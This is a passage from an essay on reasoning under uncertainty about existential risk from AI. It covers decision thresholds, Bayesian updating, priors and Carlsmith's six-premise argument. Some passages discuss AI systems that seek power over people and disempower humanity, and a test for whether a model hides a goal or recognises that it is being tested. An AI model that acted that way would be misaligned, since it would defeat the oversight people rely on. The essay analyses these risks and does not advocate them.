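Ana's donations can make sense even if she thinks extinction is unlikely. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p without it. The expected loss without the precaution is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C/L. This ratio is the decision threshold.

A group of forecasters sceptical about the danger from AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.12%, while a worried group put it at 20%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume a loss of $10 trillion.

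| Cost of the precaution | Threshold (C/L) | At a credence of 0.12% | At a credence of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.01% | Take it | Take it |
| $100 billion | 1% | Decline it | Take it |
| $3 trillion | 30% | Decline it | Decline it |

The two groups' credences differ by a factor of more than 160, but the difference matters only for precautions that cost between $12 billion and $2 trillion. Both groups should accept precautions that cost less than this and reject any that cost more.

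Few precautions are sure to work. If a precaution would remove only a fraction e of the risk, the threshold rises to C/(e × L). For a $1 billion programme that would remove a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises from 0.01% to 1%, and the sceptics should now decline it.

On the other hand, $10 trillion is far too low an estimate of the loss from extinction, since it comes to $1,250 a person. Someone who values each of eight billion lives at $10 million would put the loss at $80 quadrillion. Even at a credence of 0.12%, a precaution that was certain to work would then be worth up to $96 trillion, most of a year's output of the world economy. With a loss that large, sceptics and people who are worried have less reason to argue about the size of the risk and more reason to argue about how to reduce it.

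In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price states the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the risks of today's AI.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the day before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. The engineers could not have proved that this would happen, but they did not need proof to justify a delay, because a delay would have done far less harm than losing the shuttle and its crew.

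Price concludes that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction carry a heavier burden of proof than those who want to take it seriously. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

That limit leaves out the cost of the precaution. At a credence of one in 10 million, even a loss of $80 quadrillion justifies spending only $8 billion. That would pay for a great deal of research, but shutting down the AI industry would cost more. Price's principle is a sound reason to study the danger, but it supports expensive measures only at higher credences, and the people who propose those measures also carry a burden of proof.

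### Uncertainty as a reason for calm

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would change. He added that destruction is easier to describe than the slow growth of something new, so people who reason at length about an open future tend to talk themselves into pessimism. He accepted that AI might cause an existential catastrophe, but considered this one distant possibility among many. He recommended going ahead with AI, arguing that societies had gained on balance from going ahead with fire.

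In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) accused Cowen of reasoning that everything will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would find it reassuring that they didn't know what was going to happen. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do and giving "they kill everyone" a 1% chance would not help, because anyone could halve the figure by thinking of another hundred harmless ones.

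Alexander estimated a 33% chance of extinction, and argued that a person with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Under that rule, such a person would give 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change little". But no two of these can be true together, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%.

Alexander is right that ignorance is no evidence of safety, but Cowen has a better argument than the one Alexander attacks. If long speculation tends to produce gloom, people should lower any credence in disaster that they reached that way. It is unclear how far they should lower it. Cowen can justify declining a precaution only if the credence falls below the threshold for taking it, and "distant" could mean 5% or one in a million.

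He could also argue that the threshold is high. Slowing AI down might deprive people of enormous benefits, which raises C, and if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can be confident that a precaution would work, which lowers e. Both points are fair, but if the future is that hard to foresee, the benefits are uncertain too.

### Vast losses and tiny probabilities

The threshold C/L approaches zero as the loss grows, so a sufficiently terrible threat seems to justify any precaution, however improbable the threat. The best-known early version of this problem is Pascal's wager, which argues that people should stake everything on God because any chance of infinite happiness is worth a finite sacrifice. James answered with an imaginary letter from the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect, offering infinite happiness to all who acknowledge him. James said the letter would not move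 his audience because the hypothesis was dead for them, which explains why they would ignore it but does not show that they would be right to do so.

Yudkowsky mentions an even stranger case, in which undetectable demons will torture an unimaginable number of people if you ever say the word "Niblick". Avoiding the word would be easy, but it is just as likely that the demons will torture those people if you never say it, so the two possibilities cancel out. It makes sense to act on a threat only if there is some reason to think it more likely than its opposite.

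This test does not refute the extinction claim, which people support with detailed arguments. But it does require weighing a precaution's possible harms as well as its benefits. Delaying AI might prevent one catastrophe but also delay a medicine that would have stopped another. Anyone who counts small chances of vast losses from developing AI also has to count them from delaying it.

Price replies to the worry about tiny probabilities by pointing out that people's estimates of the chance of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer for someone who thinks the chance is 2% or 20%. It helps less with Price's own limit of one in 10 million, because nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event precisely enough to distinguish one in 10 million from one in a billion.

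### Acting now or waiting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting early and waiting for conclusive data. This is a forced option in James's sense, but waiting is still sometimes the better choice, and the threshold calculation can be extended to show when.

Take the $100 billion precaution against a loss of $10 trillion, and suppose a government's credence in the loss is 5%. That is well above the threshold of 1%, so paying now is better than never paying. But suppose that conclusive evidence will arrive in a year and that the precaution would still work then. If the government waits, it will probably learn that it can keep its money, though the catastrophe might come first. If q is the chance that the catastrophe comes within the year, the average cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is:

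10,000 × q + 100 × (0.05 − q)

The expected cost of waiting is the expected loss from an early catastrophe plus the expected price of the precaution if the evidence shows that the danger is real but still to come. This total is less than the $100 billion cost of acting at once as long as q, the chance of an early catastrophe, is below about 0.96%. If two governments both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 5%, the one that thinks the danger is decades away should therefore wait for the evidence, while the one that sees a 2% chance of catastrophe this year should pay now.

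Evidence about AI seldom arrives on a fixed date and is seldom conclusive, so waiting is less attractive than it looks in this example. Acting early becomes more attractive if governments can reverse a measure that turns out to be useless, or if the measure itself produces evidence, as Clifford hoped action would. For instance, a rule that requires AI companies to report serious failures imposes little burden and gives governments more evidence about whether they need stricter rules.

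## The Bayesian criterion: how probable is the claim, given indirect evidence?

A government needs a credence in a danger before it can compare that credence with a decision threshold. Bayesians offer a way to reach one from indirect evidence. They hold that credences should obey the laws of probability, and that people should revise them by Bayes' rule, which follows from those laws and is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister.

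Call the claim H, a rival claim R and a piece of evidence E, and write P(H|E) for the probability of H given that E is true. The probability that H and E are both true comes out the same whichever we start from:

P(H and E) = P(E) × P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H)

Dividing by P(E) gives P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E), and the same steps give a matching equation for R. If we divide the equation for H by the one for R, P(E) cancels, which leaves Bayes' theorem in odds form:

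P(H|E) / P(R|E) = (P(H) / P(R)) × (P(E|H) / P(E|R))

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which compare the two claims before the evidence comes in. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if R is true. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, which compare the claims after the evidence comes in.

Suppose Maria thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, so her prior odds of extinction are 1 to 9. A year then passes without a serious AI accident. How much she should lower her estimate depends on how much less probable she thinks such a year is if extinction is coming than if it is not.

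| Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1 to 10 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 to 18 | 5.3% |

If she thinks a quiet year is equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 10%, however many quiet years she sees.

The ratio also explains why surprising evidence can support a claim. If an event had a 2% chance under one theory and a 0.1% chance under its rival, it favours the first theory by 20 to 1, even though it was unlikely under both.

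### Weight of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good was Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, when both were breaking enemy codes at Bletchley Park. Turing had to combine many small clues, and he worked with the logarithm of the likelihood ratio so that he could add them up instead of multiplying. As Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, recalls, he named the unit the ban, because a printer in the town of Banbury supplied the sheets on which the codebreakers recorded their clues. A tenth of a ban is a deciban. Good called the logarithm the weight of evidence:

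weight of evidence in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

Adding this weight to the logarithm of the prior odds gives the logarithm of the posterior odds. Even odds are 0 decibans, and Maria's 10% is about −9.5. A ratio of 0.5 subtracts 3 decibans, and a ratio of 0.9 subtracts about half a deciban. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence people can sense directly, so Maria might reasonably feel that one quiet year at a ratio of 0.9 had taught her nothing. Yet ten independent years like it would take her from 10% to 3.7%.

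Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to throw a six one time in three. A six is twice as probable if the die is loaded, so it adds 3 decibans to the case for loading. Any other number is four-fifths as probable and subtracts about 1. If the die is loaded, the evidence for loading grows by about 0.36 decibans a throw on average. At that rate, someone who starts with a 10% probability that the die is loaded needs about 27 throws to reach 50%.

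A fair die can throw three sixes in a row, which would multiply the odds that it is loaded by 8 if a loaded die throws sixes twice as often. Turing proved that the average likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis, over all the results that might occur, is exactly 1. Evidence favouring a false hypothesis by 100 to 1 or more can therefore turn up at most one time in a hundred. This limit holds only if the probabilities used in the ratio are right, which is harder to ensure for claims about AI than for dice.

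We can add the weights of separate clues only if the clues are independent of each other, whether we assume the claim is true or false. Ten news articles about one failed safety test don't carry ten times the weight of the test, and ten experts who all changed their minds after reading the same argument don't carry ten times the weight of one such expert.

Good also wrote one of the founding papers on superintelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would do so within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but a single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave odds only slightly better than even. It favors a rival who had put the chance at 10% by less than 3 decibans.

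### Why a warning sign and its absence cannot both count

Before anyone looks at a piece of evidence, the average of the credences they might end up with must equal the credence they have now. The proof takes two lines:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not-E) × P(H|not-E)

The first line is true because E either happens or does not. The second applies the rule for joint probabilities to each term. The prior is therefore a weighted average of the two possible posteriors, a result called conservation of expected evidence. So if seeing E would raise a person's credence, not seeing it must lower it.

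Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. She runs a test that a model with a hidden goal would fail 40% of the time and a model without one would fail 5% of the time. Her estimate should rise to 47% if the model fails and fall to 6.6% if it passes. The overall chance of a failure is 8.5%, so the average of the two new estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, equals her original 10%.

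The principle forbids treating both a failed test as proof of a hidden goal and a passed test as proof that the model is hiding it. Friedrich Spee, a German priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described this kind of reasoning in 1631. An accused woman was judged guilty if she showed fear in prison and also if she stayed calm, because witches were thought to put on a brave face.

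The engineer may still grow more suspicious after a pass if she also finds signs that the model recognised the test. Her reasoning is sound as long as a pass without those signs would have reassured her, and it is more convincing if she said so beforehand.

The Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that the principle governs the size of changes in credence as well as their direction. A small chance of a large rise has to balance a large chance of a small fall. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this to worries about AI in a 2023 essay. He imagined someone who thought there was an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, would be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. Their credence in catastrophe should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But the same person might easily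 have said 10% if asked while GPT-6 was still an abstraction.

Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. In an earlier report, he estimated a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by 2070, and a 5% chance of catastrophe by then. Together these implied a chance of catastrophe of less than 8% if such systems were built. When he imagined facing a machine that surpassed people in science and strategy, he expected to be much more frightened than a risk of 8% would warrant, so he decided that 5% was too low.

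Expecting to hold a higher credence later is a reason to raise it now only if people expect to hold the later credence for good reasons. Expecting to be afraid does not always meet this condition. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will feel much more likely once the plane takes off.

A person's credence should equal the probability-weighted average of the credences they might hold later, which limits how much they can expect it to grow. Suppose a credence p has a chance q of rising to at least x times its present value. Those cases alone contribute at least q × x × p to the average, which is p, so q can be at most 1/x. Nobody should think their credence is more than 50% likely to double. Someone who puts the risk at one in five million, a figure Carlsmith takes from the philosopher David Thorstad, should see at most a one in 10,000 chance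 of ever reaching 0.2%. The same limit applies to people who are almost certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%, because their doubt would have to grow a hundredfold.

A sceptic might say that the probability of the danger is below 0.1% until a leading journal publishes the case for it, and that such a paper would raise their estimate above 1%. If they also think there is a 10% chance of seeing the paper, they contradict themselves, because a 10% chance of an estimate above 1% already implies a probability above 0.1%.

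People can still reasonably think they are more likely to grow more worried than less. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace, in which passengers on a river boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. Their credence in dying is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passengers should be 80% confident that they will see no sign and become more worried, but their credence in dying should then rise only to 10%. Somebody who thinks powerful AI is probable and probably safe may likewise grow more worried as it approaches, but raising their credence in disaster to 50% would require evidence they had not expected.

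Carlsmith once overheard someone worried about AI remark offhand, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." This standard violates conservation of expected evidence, because an experiment that can raise a credence could also have lowered it.

### When shared evidence brings people together

Bayesians disagree about how much a person's starting point matters, but they can prove that it often stops mattering. *Essays on Learning and Induction* describes the main result. If two people give probability zero to the same events, both can be certain that their credences will merge as they share more evidence.

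The two groups of forecasters had credences of 0.12% and 20% in an existential catastrophe. Suppose both see the same 20 independent observations and agree that each is twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Together the observations multiply the odds of a catastrophe by about a million, so the sceptics would end up at 99.9% and the worried group at more than 99.99%. If each observation were half as probable instead, both groups would end up close to zero.

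The evidence does not change the ratio between the two groups' odds, which stays at about 208 to 1. Their credences meet because the evidence moves both towards the same extreme. If the likelihood ratio is 1, neither credence changes, and a million observations would leave the groups at 0.12% and 20%.

*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that claims about AI usually lack a canonical probability. The essay calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks all give nearly the same number based on the available evidence. The chance that a known asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because each new observation of its orbit bears directly on the answer. By contrast, a year without an AI catastrophe fits a theory in which catastrophe comes later just as well as one in which it never comes, so each person's final number depends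 on the framework they started with.

A commenter on the essay objected that inhabitants of a planet no meteor had ever struck could still use physics to predict the impact of one the size of the Moon. The commenter thought the present world contains similarly rich evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, enough for an ideal reasoner to settle the question. The author agreed about the meteor, since everyone would accept the physics, but replied that people arguing about AI dispute the mechanism itself, and more data doesn't help if the rival theories fit all of it.

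The amount of data matters less than whether it discriminates between the theories. But two theories can fit the past equally well because their supporters adjusted them as events unfolded, and then the past may still favour one of them. Suppose that in 2020 there were many stories in which AI causes extinction and many in which people keep control of it. Versions that predicted what has since happened held 30% of the credence in the extinction stories and 60% of the credence in the control stories. The surviving versions now fit the record equally well, but the likelihood ratio for extinction is 0.5 because events ruled out more of the extinction stories. If these were the only possibilities, somebody who gave extinction a 10% probability in 2020 should now give it 5.3%. Whether the ratio is close to 1 therefore depends on what each side expected beforehand, which is hard to establish unless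 people wrote it down.

Another obstacle the essay describes is that people may disagree about which way evidence points. Suppose a new model finds many unknown security flaws in software. One person may see this as a sign that AI is becoming dangerous, and another that AI will help defenders fix flaws before criminals exploit them. Both can be coherent, because conservation of expected evidence restricts how one person updates on opposite results, not how two people update on the same result. If most new evidence divides them like this, their views will diverge further as it accumulates.

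As a remedy, the essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on which way that event should move their credences. Its example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources without human direction.

### Where the starting number comes from

*The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) contrasts the two traditional views of which priors are acceptable with a newer one. Subjectivists accept almost any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objectivists think rational priors must meet further requirements, but the simplest candidate, giving every unfamiliar claim 50%, leads to contradictions. The paper defends the newer, forward-looking view that a good prior would lead a person's later credences towards the truth as evidence comes in. This view suits a scientist who can keep collecting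 data, but it helps less with claims about extinction, because a prior might lead someone to the truth only after the danger has arrived.

In practice, a prior is a person's credence before they consider a particular piece of evidence, so it depends on what they have already taken into account. Good gives the example of a jury choosing an initial probability that a defendant is guilty. The probability is far smaller if they treat the defendant as a random person in the world than if they treat him as a random resident of the village where the crime took place. Either start can lead to the right answer, as long as the jury counts the evidence about the village exactly once. Someone who reads the arguments for AI risk, settles on 10%, and then raises that figure because the arguments are strong has counted them twice.

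I. J. Good suggested splitting the evidence into pieces and imagining they arrived in a different order. Since multiplication gives the same result in any order, a person whose final credence changes has made a mistake.

A Bayesian should almost never assign a prior of 0 or 1 to a claim about the world. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could change a prior of 0. A Gizmodo article reports that Good raised his credence in the existence of God from 0 to 0.1 for this reason.

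Priors also have to leave room for possibilities nobody has thought of. Suppose Maria gives 10% to extinction by a misaligned superintelligence, 60% to a superintelligence that people control, and 30% to "something else". She then learns of a result that had a 40% chance under the first possibility and a 20% chance under the second. The result favours extinction over control by 2 to 1, but her new credence in extinction also depends on how probable the result was under "something else". If that probability was 20%, her credence in extinction rises to 18%. If it was 80%, her credence stays at 10%, because the result supports "something else" even more strongly.

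Nobody can say how probable a result is under a theory that hasn't been formulated, so people can compare two named claims more reliably than they can give either one an absolute probability. This problem also affects calculations that put a risk very low, as Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg argued in a paper for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*. An expert's figure is the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious error, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, nearly all of it from the chance of error.

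Such difficulties lead some philosophers to reject the demand for a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks why anyone's credence that global temperature will rise more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 and not 0.75001. In the alternative it describes, a person's belief is like a committee whose members each hold a precise credence and update it separately by Bayes' theorem. If the members' credences in extinction range from 1% to 30%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 changes the range to 0.5% to 17.6%.

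Ranges can also explain a common pattern in how people bet on a marble drawn from an urn of 90. Thirty marbles are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think red more probable. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think blue more probable. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. A range does, if blue can have any probability from zero to two-thirds and people prefer bets whose chances they know.

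The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, thought that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" even for someone who knows their own mind perfectly. That seems right about the probability of extinction by 2100. But a range can also be too wide to be useful. A range that included every credence between 0 and 1 would still include all of them after any finite amount of evidence, so evidence would never narrow it. People who use ranges therefore still have to exclude some priors as unreasonable.

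### Does the probability of a one-off event mean anything?

Some critics reject any number or range because they think the probability of an unprecedented event is meaningless. Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast *Increments* and follow Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, argued this in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024). "P(doom)" is a common name for a person's credence in a catastrophe from AI. The host of Doom Debates defended Bayesian reasoning.

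Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil its account of the facts. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* uses this idea against P(doom). In 1662 the merchant John Graunt estimated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children in London died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, it would no longer have fit the records. Someone who raises their P(doom) from 5% to 7.5% after thinking of another way for AI to go wrong has no such records to check the new number against. The essay also objects that there is no agreed class of similar events from which to take a frequency. It concludes that such a number describes only the speaker's state of mind.

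Popper argued more generally against forecasting the growth of knowledge, on the grounds that people who could predict the content of tomorrow's discoveries would already have made them. His argument holds for the content of a discovery, but people can still estimate whether one will come. The experts who were asked in 2025 about the Millennium Prize problems could give a probability that AI would help to solve one without knowing how the proof would go.

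Popper also pointed out that the more content a theory has, the less probable it is, so scientists who want informative theories cannot simply look for probable ones. That fairly describes what scientists want, but a government deciding whether to pay for a precaution wants to know how likely the harm is.

A Bayesian can answer the charge of emptiness by connecting credences to bets. If Maria's credence in a claim is 0.6, she regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 that AI will solve another Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and of 0.5 that it will not. She should be willing to buy a ticket on each claim for a total of $1.10, but exactly one will pay, so she is certain to lose 10 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it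 as a test of whether a person's beliefs are self-defeating in practice.

Rob Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that people are being incoherent when they say the chance of any unprecedented event, such as total nuclear war, must be 50/50. He suggests asking them several such questions at once. Someone who says 50% for the next hundred years and 50% for the next fifty implies there is no chance of a first war in the second fifty years. Few people believe that, so most have opinions that the 50/50 rule doesn't express.

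But coherence only rules out certain combinations of credences. A person who gives extinction 10% and survival 90% is coherent, and so is a person who gives them 0.01% and 99.99%. Seamus Bradley defends imprecise probabilities in his doctoral thesis, and also criticises the claim that Dutch books force everyone to have exact credences. For example, Maria might pay at most 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true, sell one for no less than 30 cents, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Nobody could then offer her a set of bets that she would accept and be certain to lose money on.

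Scoring rules provide a different reply. The best-known rule takes the difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and squares it. Lower scores are better. Suppose Maria's credence is c but she reports r. The penalty she expects is:

c × (1 − r)² + (1 − c) × r²

Her expected penalty is lowest when the probability she reports, r, equals her credence, c, so she does best to report what she thinks. For example, if her credence is 10%, she expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 10%, 0.10 for reporting 0% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

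The rule also penalises incoherence without involving bets. If Maria has credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.5 in its denial, her total penalty is 0.41 if the claim is true and 0.61 if it is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would lower those penalties to 0.405 and 0.605 respectively.

A single outcome can be strong evidence for one forecast over another, though the Cosmos Institute's essay maintains that no outcome could settle a disagreement between someone who gives a catastrophe a 95% chance and someone who gives it 50%. The outcome can't prove either person wrong. But if the catastrophe had to happen by a certain date and does not, the first person gave that outcome a 5% chance and the second gave it 50%, so the likelihood ratio is 10 to 1 in favour of the second person, or 10 decibans. For extinction by 2100, this evidence would come much too late to guide anyone now. Whether a good record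 on shorter questions justifies trust on this one is a separate question.

These replies show that a credence in a one-off event has content. Someone who holds it is committed to some bets and precautions, and to changing their mind in particular ways, and an outcome can count against the credence. The replies don't show that the evidence determines one correct number, so they don't answer the complaint about non-canonical probabilities.

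When the evidence leaves a range of probabilities, a single figure such as 15% hides how much of the answer came from the prior. Whether that matters depends on the decision. Suppose Maria puts the probability of a danger between 1% and 30%. A precaution that is worth taking if the probability is above 0.01% is worth taking anywhere in her range. If the threshold is 10%, her range doesn't settle the decision, and she has a reason to look for evidence that would raise the low end above 10% or bring the high end below it.

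## Theoretical arguments and formal models

Much of the case for and against an existential catastrophe from AI consists of arguments, which add no new observations. It is not obvious how an argument could rationally change anyone's credence. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that people already believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so they could never learn anything from a proof.

People have not worked out all the consequences of their beliefs, so they can learn from an argument that their credences are inconsistent. Suppose Maria is 80% sure that people will build a superintelligence by 2100, and 50% sure that if they do, they will have lost control of it by then. She puts the probability of both at 5%, though her other two answers imply 40%. She has to change at least one of the three numbers, but the argument doesn't determine which. She could raise the 5%, or decide that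 she was too sure of the other two and lower one or both.

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour raised a related problem, which philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Scientists often support a new theory with facts that are already known. When Copernicus argued in 1543 that the Earth goes round the Sun, he relied partly on observations that went back to antiquity. One was that Mars sometimes seems to stop and move backwards across the sky, which on his theory happens whenever the Earth overtakes it. But an astronomer who already knew this gave the observation a probability of 1, so it was equally probable under every theory. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and the observation should not have changed the astronomer's credence in Copernicus's theory.

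Daniel Garber answered in 1983 that the astronomer does learn something new, namely that the theory implies the observation. He treated this logical fact as evidence with a probability of its own. AI engineers can learn something new in the same way. They have known for years that companies train models by rewarding certain behaviour, without writing goals into them directly, but an argument that such training tends to produce unintended goals could still be new to them.

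Suppose Maria gives catastrophe a 10% chance, and somebody offers to derive it from facts she already accepts. She thinks she has a 50% chance of finding no fault in the derivation if catastrophe is coming, and a 20% chance if it is not, because clever people can argue well for false conclusions. Her credence should then rise to 22% if she finds no fault and fall to 6.5% if she finds one. The weight she should give an argument therefore depends on how easily somebody could have argued as persuasively for a false conclusion.

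Garber's answer explains why credence in a theory rises when someone derives an old observation from it, but not why the observation still supports the theory years later, when everyone knows both the observation and the derivation. One proposal is to ask what people's credence would be if they had never heard of the observation. That is hard to estimate for somebody who has thought about AI for a decade.

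### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) presents a leading argument, with six premises, that AI could cause a catastrophe. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking; that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and that understand fairly accurately what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six estimates gives his probability that all the premises are true.

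| By 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
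| 5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least sure of the premises about alignment and disempowerment. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power in any situation, but perhaps not so hard to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. Developers could train strongly against any power-seeking they observed, and ordinary testing would reveal many problems. He also thought that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was far short of the end of human control.

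He rounded the product to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022, about a year after he first released the report, he raised his estimate to above 10%.

Modest changes to several premises can produce a change of that size. Raising the first five premises by ten percentage points each, and the last to 100%, gives 12.7%. Lowering all six by ten points gives 1.6%. Someone who thinks recent progress in AI has established the first two premises, and keeps Carlsmith's other figures, gets 9.9%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the premises produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

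The *Alignment Newsletter* reports that the AI researcher Rohin Shah put his own numbers into the argument without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. That is close to Carlsmith's result, given how sensitive the product is to each number. But both used the same list of premises, which may have made their answers more similar.

### Are long arguments biased?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people can make almost any claim look improbable by splitting it into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. He calls this the multiple stage fallacy. Someone who will not go above 80% for any step will give a six-step claim at most 26% and a ten-step claim at most 11%, however good the evidence.

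People may also fail to imagine what it would mean for the earlier premises to be true. When Carlsmith's readers estimate the probability of disempowerment, they are supposed to imagine that AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage and that the precautions against this have failed. A reader who did so might put disempowerment at 70% instead of 40%, which would raise the overall probability from 5.1% to 9%.

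Carlsmith discusses both problems and adds that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, but this is weak support because he was used to the longer version and tried to keep his numbers consistent with it.

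In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that figure was much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* attributes their disagreement partly to the structure of their models. Carlsmith's model requires six things to all happen for a catastrophe, while in Soares's any one of several things is enough. With six independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 20% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 74%.

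Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports a survey that seems at first to show the fallacy. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, about his premises. By May 2023 their median answers for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. Their median answer for the whole argument was 1%, five times as high.

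The gap could also arise because multiplying the median probabilities of the premises can give a different result from taking the median of each forecaster's product. Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities to two premises. The first gives them 100% and 20%, the second gives them 20% and 100%, and the third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. But the first two forecasters would put the whole argument at 20% and the third would put it at 4%, so the median for the whole argument is 20%. The gap is again fivefold, even though all three forecasters multiplied correctly.

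Multiplying the probabilities is valid. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, its probability is the product of the six conditional probabilities, so a wrong answer means at least one of them is wrong. Carlsmith also points out that people who estimate the conclusion directly may overlook how much it requires. For example, "AI will take over" sounds like a single event, though a great deal would have to happen first.

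Others think long arguments make people too confident. In "Of Commerce" (1752), David Hume warned against planning on too long a chain of consequences, because something is sure to happen that upsets the reasoning. Many sceptical forecasters discount multi-step arguments for AI risk. Carlsmith partly shares the worry. He felt that his picture was "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways nobody discussed beforehand. If he left out a necessary step that has a 50% chance of happening, the true probability is half his estimate.

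The 5% could therefore be too low or too high. Hume's warning also applies to detailed stories about how people will avoid a catastrophe. These stories are easy to overlook when only people who predict disaster have to list their premises.

### Survival stories

A commenter on an early version of Carlsmith's report, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, objected that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that there will be none, and thought this was far too confident. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what could justify such confidence. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

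- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
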